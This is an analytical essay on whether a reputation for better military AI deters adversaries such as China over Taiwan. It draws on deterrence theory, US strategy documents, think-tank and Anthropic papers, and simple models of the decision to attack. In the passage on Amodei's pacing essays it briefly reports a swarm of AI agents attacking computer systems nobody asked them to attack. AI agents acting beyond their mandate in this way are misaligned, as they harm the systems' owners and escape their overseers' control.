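# Does a Reputation for Better Military AI Deter Adversaries?

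## The claim that a reputation for better military AI deters

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. States have long tried to deter attacks by holding weapons that others fear. Some US officials, policy institutes and AI companies now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They argue that a country will face fewer attacks if its rivals believe it is ahead in military AI, and that this is one reason to compete for the lead.

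The claim concerns perceived AI superiority, which is an adversary's belief that another state's military use of AI is better than its own. This belief can be false, so a state with mediocre systems might deter rivals for years because it has a good reputation. A real lead deters no one if no rival has noticed it. On this point, the security analyst Nishank Motwani quotes Thomas Hobbes's line that the "reputation of power is power" in The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence*.

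### The terms

Take a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a war that much American defense planning has in view. The United States deters it by denial if Chinese leaders expect the landing to fail, for instance because drones and missiles would sink the transport ships. It deters by punishment if they expect to take the island and then to suffer for it, through strikes on naval bases or the loss of foreign trade. The US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 contains something of each. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?*, quotes its promise of "a strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and parts of the Philippines. It also quotes a promise of "devastating strikes" against targets anywhere in the world. (The public version leaves "denial defense"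 undefined, and long-range strikes could serve denial as well if they hit the invasion force.)

General deterrence operates in ordinary years, when Chinese leaders look at the balance of forces and do not seriously consider invading Taiwan. Immediate deterrence is the attempt to stop a particular attack that an adversary is considering in a crisis, for example by moving ships and issuing warnings if China began loading an invasion fleet. Compellence begins after the adversary has acted. An example would be the United States using threats to make China lift a blockade of Taiwan.

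An adversary also has to judge a state's capability and its resolve separately. A state's reputation for capability is what others believe it could do in a war, and its reputation for resolve is how willing they believe it is to fight and accept losses. Chinese leaders might be sure that American forces could sink their fleet and still doubt that a president would risk thousands of sailors to do it. A lead in AI mainly affects capability.

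In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) uses the strategist Thomas Schelling's list of what a deterrent threat needs. The state has to communicate the threat clearly. It has to know what the adversary values, or it may threaten something the adversary doesn't care about. It has to make the threat credible, and costly signals can help, since these are acts that a state without the capability or resolve would find too expensive or risky. It also has to reassure the adversary, which has no reason to hold back if it expects punishment whatever it does. The US National Defense Strategy includes a reassurance of this sort, disclaiming any aim of "dominating, humiliating, or strangling China", as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026).

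Whether a reputation for better military AI deters an adversary depends on how that adversary sees it, and adversaries differ. Lonergan cites Dima Adamsky's work on Russia, where strategists treat deterrence as a continuum that extends into the use of force. In the usual Western view, deterrence has failed once force is used.

### What "better military AI" could refer to

A lead in submarines is a fairly definite thing. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to nuclear weapons in a comparison that Lonergan takes from Michael Horowitz, and militaries build it into other things. The essay groups the present and near-term uses under four heads:

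- **Intelligence analysis:** software that sorts large volumes of data quickly.
- **Decision support:** tools that recommend actions, model scenarios or look for the holes in a plan, and AI agents to which commanders delegate some decisions.
- **Weapons:** drones that maneuver, evade countermeasures and close in on targets by themselves, and potentially parts of the nuclear forces and their command systems.
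- **Cyber operations:** finding weaknesses in software, in order to repair them or to break in.

A state can be ahead in one of these and behind in another. They also differ in how visible they are to rivals. Foreign observers can watch a drone swarm in an exercise, but they can't see software that cuts a headquarters' planning time from days to hours. A rival learns of that software through espionage, boasting or the war itself. Motwani writes in The National Interest that nobody has a measure of AI capability comparable to a count of tanks, missiles or submarines.

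Lonergan argues that three properties of AI make signaling difficult. The first is uncertainty. Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve and which military uses will matter. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whom the essay cites, expect AI to help most with organization, planning and logistics, but not to replace human judgment in the confusion of battle. An adversary that shares their view could acknowledge the American lead in AI but give it little weight. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study for the British government, lists "deep uncertainty around AI impacts" among its most important findings.

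Private ownership of the leading models is another obstacle, because a government that wants to deter with AI needs the cooperation of firms whose interests may differ from its own. A public dispute in the United States showed this in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted restrictions on their military use. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, describes how the Pentagon threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let it effectively commandeer Claude, or to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. According to the newspaper report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the Air Force then ordered contractors in July to strip Anthropic products from weapons and control software by September 1, and within a month told them to disregard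 the order for now. National Security Agency officials had meanwhile argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model it would be far harder for them to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. A foreign intelligence service following these events would learn that American models are very good, but also that the American military's access to them was in dispute.

A state that wants to show off an AI capability is also trying to prove something that outsiders cannot inspect and that its own engineers understand only in part. The engineers who build a generative model often cannot work out why it produced a given output. Firms keep their models and training data secret, and even models that their makers describe as open come without full disclosure. Militaries have their own reasons for secrecy.

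Lonergan separates two questions that public debate tends to treat as one. The first is how to deter a rival from building or using certain AI, for example by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The second is whether a state's own AI helps it deter attacks in general, which is the question the claim about reputation addresses. On this second question, Lonergan finds effects in both directions. Autonomous weapons may make a threat more credible if the adversary knows about them, but they also weaken reassurance, since the adversary may doubt that anyone could call them off if it complied. Speed increases the harm an adversary expects from punishment and makes punishment harder to block, but it also weakens reassurance. Better information about the other side should reduce misjudgments if the algorithms are reliable, though Edward Geist has argued that AI may be more useful for deceiving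 an enemy than for seeing through one. Lonergan does not expect AI to affect deterrence uniformly, and offers these points as propositions for other researchers to test.

### Who makes the claim, and what they cite for it

In official US documents, the claim is mostly a premise. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) commits the country to technological advantage in areas "integral to deterring attack and prevailing in conflict". Its three priority areas are AI and autonomy, undersea warfare, and space. It aims for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but its wording for AI is a little more modest, seeking "competitive advantage" in a "rapidly evolving area". The strategy also acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about what some fast-moving technologies will mean for national security, and when. The passage that ties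 technological advantage to deterrence gives no example of an adversary that such an advantage deterred.

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of January 9. It seeks "Military AI Dominance" in what it describes as a race where "speed wins". The Secretary of War orders seven lead projects, including one on new ways of fighting with AI-enabled systems and one on AI agents for managing battles, and wants the newest commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum mentions deterrence once, in describing Project Grant, an intelligence project meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". It doesn't explain the second phrase, but if that means acting on an adversary and measuring how it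 responds, the project would gather the kind of evidence that the claim needs. The rest is about lethality, efficiency and pace, and the memorandum cites nothing on how foreign governments see American AI.

The publicity around it was more openly about reputation. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* sets the aim of becoming the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". The Space Force's April announcement, *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, promises the Department of the Air Force "decisive decision advantage over near-peer adversaries". Such language may help persuade a rival that the lead is real. But it is hard to reconcile with the National Defense Strategy, issued two weeks after the January memorandum, in which the same department disclaimed any wish to dominate China.

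The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy institute chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, makes a much fuller argument. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States adopt an offset strategy, which uses technology to make up for an opponent's strengths elsewhere, as the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy tried to do a decade earlier. The United States would rebuild its forces around sensors, AI and autonomous machines, so that it keeps its edge and "displays credible deterrence". The strategy would deter mainly by denial. The project's first version, in 2022, aimed to "deny China's theory of victory", meaning China's idea of how it would win.

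Their support for this consists of visits to the Ukrainian front, tabletop exercises, the views of more than a hundred experts, and an invented history of a war over Taiwan in 2027 that the United States loses. The visits and exercises are evidence about how AI and drones change fighting, but not about governments that considered an attack and dropped the idea. The invented war even counts against a simple version of the claim. American companies are leading the AI revolution, and China attacks anyway because the Pentagon has been too slow to absorb what they make. Thousands of cheap American drones disrupt the landing as planned, but they run out while Chinese factories keep producing. By the authors' own account, then, a national lead in AI deters little until it reaches the armed forces in quantity. In the opening letter of the same authors' report, Schmidt and the project's president,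 Ylli Bajraktari, add two cautions. Many innovations no longer give lasting advantages, so a reputation built on them would need constant renewal. And a battlefield on which nobody can hide "paradoxically raises the risk of preemption while favoring defense".

Among companies, Anthropic makes the claim most plainly in *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for the near future. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression." That sentence closes a passage on how AI would help defenders keep Chinese hackers out of American networks, so it may refer to deterrence by denial, but the paper gives neither an argument nor a source for it. *2028* does report that executives at leading Chinese AI laboratories worry that a shortage of computing power will leave China further behind,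 though their worry is about AI development and not the armed forces. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The remark shows that one informed observer believed in an American lead in one field, but it could support a call to catch up as easily as a call for restraint. Elsewhere, the paper reports that Chinese military strategists see "intelligentization", the rebuilding of their forces around AI, as the way to overtake the United States.

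Anthropic also expects a government to be able to field a model's new military capabilities within "weeks, not years". Lyons and colleagues portray a Pentagon that needs years to field almost anything. A lead in the laboratory is less likely to deter a rival that expects slow adoption. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the matter, because the measures it recommends, such as tighter controls on chip exports, would hold back its Chinese competitors.

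The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported it (the carrot). Under this plan, even the worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they gave up competing, took the benefits and did "not fight a superior foe". Part of this is deterrence, but getting a rival to abandon a competition it has already entered is closer to compellence, which is harder to achieve with the same reputation. Amodei called the plan a "current guess" and cited no past case in which a technological lead had this effect. The physicist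 Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was "fundamentally flawed" and against America's own security interests. By January 2026 Amodei was stressing limits. According to The Decoder, the central demand of another of his essays was that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

### The argument as five links

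These documents go from "we are ahead" to "they will not attack" in a sentence or less. The second claim follows from the first only if five conditions hold, all of them about the adversary.

1. **It believes in the lead.** The adversary's leaders have to think that the other side's armed forces use AI better than their own. Admiration for American chatbots is not enough.
2. **It thinks the lead would change the outcome of a war.** Chinese planners could grant that American software is superior and still expect missile stocks, shipyards and the width of the Pacific to decide a war over Taiwan.
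3. **It thinks the holder of the lead would fight.** This is a matter of resolve, and better software gives Beijing little information about what a president would do.
4. **It therefore judges attack to be worse than refraining.** The comparison has two sides. A leader who expects waiting to mean the permanent loss of Taiwan, or of office, may accept poor odds.
5. **It responds by refraining.** The same fear could instead lead it to arm, to hide and disperse its forces, or to strike early, before the gap widens.

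Each of the five conditions depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts about each add up. If, for illustration, each had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conditions are also matters of degree, so a slight change in the expected odds might dissuade a leader who is close to a decision. A government may also hold back from attacking this year because of an American lead while building the forces that would let it attack later.

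All this applies only where the lead in AI affects an adversary's decision to attack. Nuclear weapons, trade and the difficulty of crossing a defended strait may already be enough to restrain China. If so, the absence of an attack is not evidence that AI deters.

### From deterrence to competing for the lead

Even if all five conditions hold, a state should not necessarily compete for the lead, because competing takes money and creates risks, and brings only additional deterrence in return. Let *d* be the reduction in the probability of war that the extra effort brings, *H* the harm such a war would do, *C* the cost of the effort, and *R* the expected harm from the competition itself, such as accidents with hastily built systems or a rival's build-up in response. As far as deterrence goes, the effort is worth making if *d* × *H* is greater than *C* + *R*. Because *H* is enormous for a war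 between nuclear powers, even a small *d* could justify a great deal of spending. But *R* may include a higher chance of the same war, and the money might deter more if spent on submarines or ammunition.

The Department of War asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but its memorandum estimates neither risk. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers and users intend. Anthropic treats a large lead as a way to lower the risks of competing, because companies and governments in a close race feel pressure to skip safety measures. This reasoning supports being far ahead, but it is less reassuring about the period when both sides are still trying to get there.

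Amodei's own assessment shifted during 2026. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation to enforce the idea, with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and government-backed pacing of the most advanced systems. He still rejected a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

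According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection that China would benefit from any delay by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. On this view, a country can give up part of its lead for safety. How much it can give up without weakening deterrence depends on how deterrence varies with the size of the lead. Anthropic puts the present lead at several months or more and the desirable one at 12 to 24 months, but doesn't estimate how much less likely an attack would be at 24 months than at six.

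## How believing a rival has better AI could change the decision to attack

How much a bigger lead in AI would deter an adversary depends on how close the adversary already is to attacking. Political scientists often analyze that decision with a simple model in which a government compares what it expects from a war with what it has in peace. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) uses this model to work out how robotic weapons affect threats between states. The model leaves out a great deal, but it helps identify which beliefs a reputation for better AI has to change to deter an attack, and by how much.

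### The attacker's calculation

Let *p* be the attacker's own estimate of its chance of winning, *V* the value it places on the prize, and *c* what it expects the war to cost, win or lose. It attacks if

*p* × *V* − *c* > *S*

where *S* is the value it places on leaving things as they are. A reputation for better AI works mainly on *p*.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *c* is 40 and *S* is 0, so the attacker breaks even at a 40 percent chance of winning. If it puts its chance at 55 percent, it expects a payoff of 55 − 40 = 15 and attacks. If it comes to believe that the defender has better AI and lowers its estimate to 35 percent, it expects −5 and does not attack. If the same belief lowers its estimate only to 45 percent, it expects 5 and still attacks.

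Believing that a defender has better AI changes an adversary's decision only if it lowers the adversary's estimated chance of success below the level at which it would attack. Suppose that level is 40 percent. An adversary that would otherwise estimate its chances at 70 percent may still attack despite the defender's large AI lead, while one that estimates them at 20 percent is already deterred by missiles and geography. Defenders rarely know the adversary's estimate, so they usually can't tell whether a 24-month lead would deter an attack that a six-month lead would not.

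AI can also raise *c*. If an attacker still sees a 55 percent chance of winning but expects AI-guided retaliation to raise the cost of the war from 40 to 60, the expected value of attacking is again −5. Raising *c* is deterrence by punishment, whereas lowering *p* is deterrence by denial. A lead in AI does not reduce *V*, so a leader who values the prize at 150 and expects a cost of 40 would still expect +12.5 from attacking with a 35 percent chance of winning. *S* can also fall below zero. A leader who expects peace to bring a decline worth −20 would prefer a war worth −5, which is the motive for a preventive attack.

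### A defender that might stay out

So far the attacker has taken it for granted that the defender will fight. China could not be sure of this in a war over Taiwan, because the United States has no treaty obligation to defend the island. Let *q* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the defender fights. If the defender stays out, the attacker takes the prize at a cost of only 10 and gains 90. With *S* still at zero, it attacks if

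*q* × (*p* × *V* − *c*) + (1 − *q*) × 90 > 0

With *p* at 0.35, the left side comes to 90 − 95*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is about 0.947. The attacker expects to come out of a war worse off, and it will still attack unless it thinks the defender at least 95 percent likely to fight. The more it doubts the defender's resolve, the lower its estimate of its own chances has to be before it holds back:

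| Attacker's estimate that the defender will fight | Highest chance of winning at which it still holds back |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 95% | 35% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 80% | 17.5% |
| 70% | about 1% |
| below 69% | none: it attacks even if it expects certain defeat in a war with the defender |

The attacker in this example is hard to deter because it gains so much if the defender stays out and suffers relatively little harm if the defender fights. If the harm from war were 100 instead of 40, perhaps because the war might turn nuclear, an attacker with a 35 percent chance of winning would hold back once it thought the defender was 58 percent likely to fight. But even then, a better AI reputation cannot deter an attacker that expects the defender to stay out.

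A lead in AI should make the defender somewhat more willing to fight, because it improves the defender's chances and may save some of its soldiers. In Sterbenz and Trager's model, the defender fights if its chance of winning, (1 − *p*), times the value it places on the prize exceeds its costs. A defender that values Taiwan's independence at 50 and expects a war to cost it 40 would still not fight if *p* fell from 0.55 to 0.35, because its expected gain before costs would rise only from 22.5 to 32.5. Better AI does not make the defender value Taiwan's independence more. It also does little to reduce the cost of war, because in a war between strong states most of the damage comes from enemy attacks on bases, ships and cities.

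### Whether cheap force makes threats less convincing

In *Cheap Threats*, a 2016 book on why the United States struggles to coerce weak states, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that military superiority of this kind can even damage a state's reputation for resolve. From the late Cold War on, the United States made force easier to use through a volunteer army, private contractors, precision airpower, drones, help from allies and borrowed money. When force is easy to use, a government that cares little about an issue can threaten it as readily as one that cares a lot, so the target learns nothing from the threat about how long that government would keep fighting. AI would take this trend further.

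Chamberlain's evidence is that American compellent threats worked 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent of the time afterward. The political scientist Todd Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that these percentages rest on 19 cases, eleven from the Cold War and eight from later, and that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.198 in the statistical sense). He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

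- In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. There is no evidence that the threat ever reached Chinese officials.
- In 1970, American warships supposedly made Syria abandon its invasion of Jordan. The ships were there to keep the Soviet Union out, and mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks.
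- In 1972, American bombing supposedly forced North Vietnam to sign a peace agreement. It had accepted nearly the same terms three months earlier.

Without these three cases, the Cold War rate drops to 27 percent and the contrast disappears. Sechser calls the cases ambiguous and concludes that compellence has always been hard for the United States.

He also doubts the logic, because if force really were cheap for the United States, adversaries would have no reason to think Americans would stop using it. He thinks force is "not cheap enough". Airstrikes are cheap, but the long ground campaigns that might impose America's will on a stubborn opponent are still very expensive. In 2011, President Obama announced that no American ground troops would go to Libya, so Muammar Qaddafi could see exactly how far the United States would go. When a government takes great care to avoid casualties, it may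 reveal that casualties would make it quit. Beijing could likewise see a heavily automated American force as a sign that Washington hopes to lose few lives in a war and might quit if many Americans died.

The political scientist Amy Zegart takes nearly the opposite view from Chamberlain in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014). She argues that sending ground troops proves a government is willing to start a fight, but not that it will still be fighting in three years, once the public tires of casualties. Drones put no pilots at risk, so a threat to keep sending them is believable. Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending American war colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to the abstract of her article on the survey, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, the officers found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. Foreign officers are closer to the people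 who matter for deterrence than American students or voters are. However, Stanford reported when the research came out that the opportunity Zegart identifies is for states with armed drones facing states without them. It would therefore not extend to deterring China, which has many drones.

Sterbenz and Trager argue that, to be convincing, a signal only has to involve a sacrifice in proportion to the losses expected in the war it threatens. A war fought with autonomous weapons against a weak opponent that can't hit back would bring few losses, so even a cheap deployment is convincing. When the opponent can do great damage in return, with two nuclear powers as the extreme case, moving some drones to the front is very weak evidence that a government is willing to suffer that damage. On this account, cheap force need not ruin a threat as Chamberlain fears, but the advantage Zegart describes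 largely disappears in the rivalry between the United States and China, where American officials most want it.

These arguments all concern compellence or apply to it as much as to deterrence. Deterrent threats may need less proof, but the defender still has to convince the adversary that it would accept the losses of a war.

### Risking machines instead of troops

During the Cold War, the United States stationed soldiers in West Germany to counter doubts about its resolve. Zegart describes them as tripwire forces, because a Soviet invasion would have killed some of them and their deaths would have drawn the United States into the war. If robots replace the soldiers, an invader can destroy them without killing anyone.

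Two incidents in 2015 suggest that governments react differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the crew explains the difference. He asked 28 people with military experience, in seven teams, to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. None of them recommended military strikes, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The other three teams learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died, and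 all three recommended strikes.

Seven games is a very small sample, but if three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whether a drone or a crewed aircraft was shot down, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed games only one time in 35. In a survey experiment with 158 US officers, respondents also favored a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. The teams in the drone games still responded to the attack, proposing diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

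Lin-Greenberg sees this restraint as good because it can keep a crisis from escalating. But it may also weaken deterrence, since adversaries who expect a mild response may be more willing to shoot. He reports another wargame in which this happened. Sterbenz and Trager expect that a willingness to put people in danger will become an even stronger signal of resolve as machines do more of the fighting.

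Tripwires may never have worked very well, though. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small deployments do little to deter, and that troops sent to deter an attack should be able to shift the local balance of power on their own. In a shorter version, *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021), they call token forces "militarily ornamental". Slack defends tripwires in a University of Chicago dissertation, arguing that scholars underestimate their political power. If Reiter and Poast are right, replacing a token garrison with machines would sacrifice less deterrence than it seems, and the important question would be whether the machines could stop an invasion. Several thousand drones that could sink a landing fleet would deter by denial, even if the public didn't care about losing them.

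Machines can also serve as a tripwire in another way, by taking the decision to fight out of human hands. Steven Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that fire on any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. The defender announces that it has switched them to autonomous mode. A crewed fleet approaches. Its commander no longer has to guess whether a president will lose his nerve, only whether the weapons work. Sacks distinguishes four situations:

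| | The attacker believes the weapons will fire as announced | The attacker is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are reliable** | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| **The weapons are unreliable** | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of these, because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if the attacker crosses it. A tripwire bluff deters just as well until the attacker discovers the defender's weakness, when it may attack to exploit it. An inflated reputation therefore protects the defender only while the weakness stays secret. In single-side uncertainty, the defender has good weapons but tested them in secret, so the attacker has no reason to think they are good. In brinkmanship deterrence, neither side knows what the weapons will do, and the attacker has to decide whether to run the risk.

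The main weakness of this idea is that nobody can see from outside how much autonomy a system has, a point that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) makes in another context. The defender could announce that the weapons are on automatic but secretly keep a human in charge, so the attacker would still have to guess at the defender's resolve. Even if a blockade fires as promised, the attacker may lose some ships, destroy the machines and then wait to see whether the defender sends people. Extending the idea to nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous, since an error could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

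### Fear, doubt and wishful thinking

In practice, leaders form an impression of their chances rather than calculating a value for *p*, as assumed in the formula. A rival's AI could affect that impression in ways that have little to do with what the AI can do.

Sacks suggests that an adversary that cannot predict how an autonomous weapon will behave may hold back for fear that the weapon has an ability its own forces cannot match. Showing one new weapon in an exercise could strengthen this fear, because observers would infer that better ones remain hidden. Sacks offers this as reasoning and does not test it. He cites a 2013 text from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, according to which a state deters better if new concepts and doctrine make that state hard for an adversary to predict. At least some Chinese strategists therefore accept the principle, though as advice on how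 China should deter others. Fear of surprise could also make a government strike early.

Aversion to unknown odds could also deter an attacker. In an example that the strategist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or on one whose mix they don't know. Most prefer the known urn, even though they have no reason to expect worse luck from the other. Similarly, a rival's AI could deter an attacker without lowering its best guess of its chance of winning. Say the attacker puts that chance somewhere between 30 and 60 percent. The midpoint of 45 percent gives +5 in the earlier example, so a leader who goes by the midpoint attacks. At 30 percent the result is −10, so a leader who gives most weight to the worst case does not. But bets on urns are very different from decisions about war, and the aversion favors peace only if waiting seems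 less uncertain than fighting. Sacks ultimately recommends openness over mystery, partly because research on crisis bargaining suggests that unclear signals invite opportunistic attacks.

Leaders may also lose confidence in their own side. An invasion depends on a battle network, the linked sensors, communications, data processing, commanders and weapons that a military uses to find and strike targets. If a rival has a reputation for AI-assisted hacking, planners may wonder whether their network will still work. If the rival is also known for deception, they may distrust the data they used to train their own systems. Sacks gives some reasons to think that Chinese leaders would be sensitive to such doubts. Their theory of victory relies on controlling how a conflict escalates, and an opponent's autonomous weapons are hard to control. The leaders also distrust their officers' ability to make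 complex decisions when the situation is unclear. This shows that the self-doubt exists, but not that American AI has made it worse. China's military also hopes to use AI to compensate for its officers' shortcomings, so the doubt may encourage a build-up more than restraint.

People can overrate a new technology. According to a 2016 publication from the Center for a New American Security, 67 percent of the American public believed that drones survive better than crewed aircraft in heavily defended areas, and 64 percent believed that they fly equally well in the same weather. Both beliefs were false. Foreign general staffs know far more about drones than the average voter does, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to them. But politicians decide whether to go to war. Horowitz reports that he and Lauren Kahn found the most overconfidence in AI among people who knew a little about it,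 which may describe a head of government better than the engineers who advise one.

Wishful thinking works in the other direction, because a leader who badly wants the prize may look for reasons to believe that the other side's AI won't matter. AI may supply some of those reasons. CISS, a research institute in Islamabad, warns that planning tools can make a war look more calculable than it is. A staff that sees precise forecasts of losses and enemy reactions may accept risks it would not have taken on a general's hunch. This argument, too, has no data behind it. There is more evidence that leaders can acknowledge a rival's superiority and still discount it. Chamberlain's case studies, as Sechser summarizes them, show that Saddam Hussein in 1991 and 2003 and Qaddafi in 2011 expected the United States to "drop a few bombs and go home". They recognized the strength of American technology but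 wrongly thought they could outlast it.

An attacker may also expect to achieve its goal before the defender's advantage has any effect. Poast and Reiter argue that states attack despite a tripwire when they believe they can quickly seize what they want as a fait accompli. A lead in AI would deter such an attacker only if the systems were already in place and working in the first days of the attack.

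### When the hype fades

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes three stages in how people judge a technology. In the first, people expect more than the technology can deliver, and operators trust it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot them down. In the second stage, disappointments and accidents create a "trust gap", in which the technology keeps improving but people expect less of it than it can deliver. At the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature weapons, yet leading Union generals distrusted them and kept using muzzle-loaders. In a more recent survey, soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones for air support even when told that the two could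 do the same things. In the third stage, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

Horowitz writes about how far states trust their own systems and what this means for nuclear stability. But a rival's opinion of those systems could go through the same stages, which would affect deterrence. The earlier example, with invented figures, can illustrate how. The prize is again worth 100 and the war costs 40. The defender's AI improves throughout, so the attacker's true chance of winning falls steadily.

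| Stage | Attacker's true chance | Chance it believes it has | Expected gain, by its own estimate | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | 45% | 35% | −5 | Holds back, though war would have paid |
| Trust gap | 38% | 50% | +10 | Attacks, though war will not pay |
| Calibration | 35% | 35% | −5 | Holds back, correctly |

In this illustration, deterrence fails in the middle period, when the defender is stronger than it was during the hype. A government that built its reputation on exaggerated claims may therefore be safe for some years, until its rival stops believing it just as the systems begin to work. The rival might lose that belief after a conspicuous accident or after the systems perform poorly in another country's war. The defender's own reaction to accidents could have the same effect. Horowitz notes that early accidents may turn a bureaucracy against a technology, and a rival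 that saw the defender drop its own systems would have reason to doubt them.

The sequence isn't inevitable. Horowitz points out that some products, such as DVD players, improved gradually and never went through a hype cycle. A rival might also be overly impressed by American hacking tools while dismissing American drone swarms.

The two sides can also be at different stages of AI hype. Suppose the defender still believes the hype and gives itself a 65 percent chance of winning, while the attacker has become disillusioned and puts its own chance at 50 percent. The estimates add up to 115 percent, so at least one side is overestimating its chances. Both then have reason to stand firm in a crisis, and war becomes more likely because the defender believes in its AI lead and the attacker does not.

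## How a state can make its AI lead believed

When two governments disagree about who would win a war, the one with better AI can try to settle the disagreement by demonstrating its systems. But a rival that watches a demonstration also learns something about how to copy or defeat the system.

### What a disclosure gives away

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country comes under nuclear attack, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets put off announcing it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) contrast this machine, which would have worked just as well after an announcement, with some real capabilities that would not. If North Korea learned which flaws American hackers could use to disable its missiles, it could repair them. If the United States claimed the capability without offering proof, North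 Korea might not believe it.

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that the choice depends largely on two variables. One is how unique the capability is, since a state with several ways to do the same job can afford to lose one of them. The other is how well the adversary can respond. If a countermeasure takes ten years, the capability stays useful for most of that time. Long told the journal International Security (2021) that the ideal candidate for disclosure is not very unique and takes the adversary a long time to counter. A unique capability with an easy fix stays secret "forever", and the other two combinations are harder to judge. Their examples come from the Cold War, but the same grid works for AI:

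| | The adversary can respond quickly | The adversary can respond only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **One of a kind** | Conceal: the only known flaw in an enemy's air-defense software | Hard to judge: a targeting model trained on years of sensor data that the enemy lacks |
| **One of several** | Hard to judge: one of many flaws that a model has found in enemy software | Reveal: mass-produced attack drones, in a force that can also sink ships with missiles and submarines |

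AI could allow a state to reveal some capabilities that it would otherwise have to keep secret. If a model can find hundreds of flaws in an enemy's software, each one is expendable, and the state could disclose a few to prove that it has more. But the enemy, once warned, might run a similar model over its own code and find the rest.

A state can sometimes soften the trade-off by showing what a system can do while hiding how it works. Green and Long believe that the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it fed misleading details to Soviet spies. In *Article Review 145*, a review of their work, Holmes (2020) suggests that a navy could prove it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing the technical details of its missiles and sensors. A military could likewise publish how many targets an AI system found in an exercise but keep the model and the data behind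 it secret.

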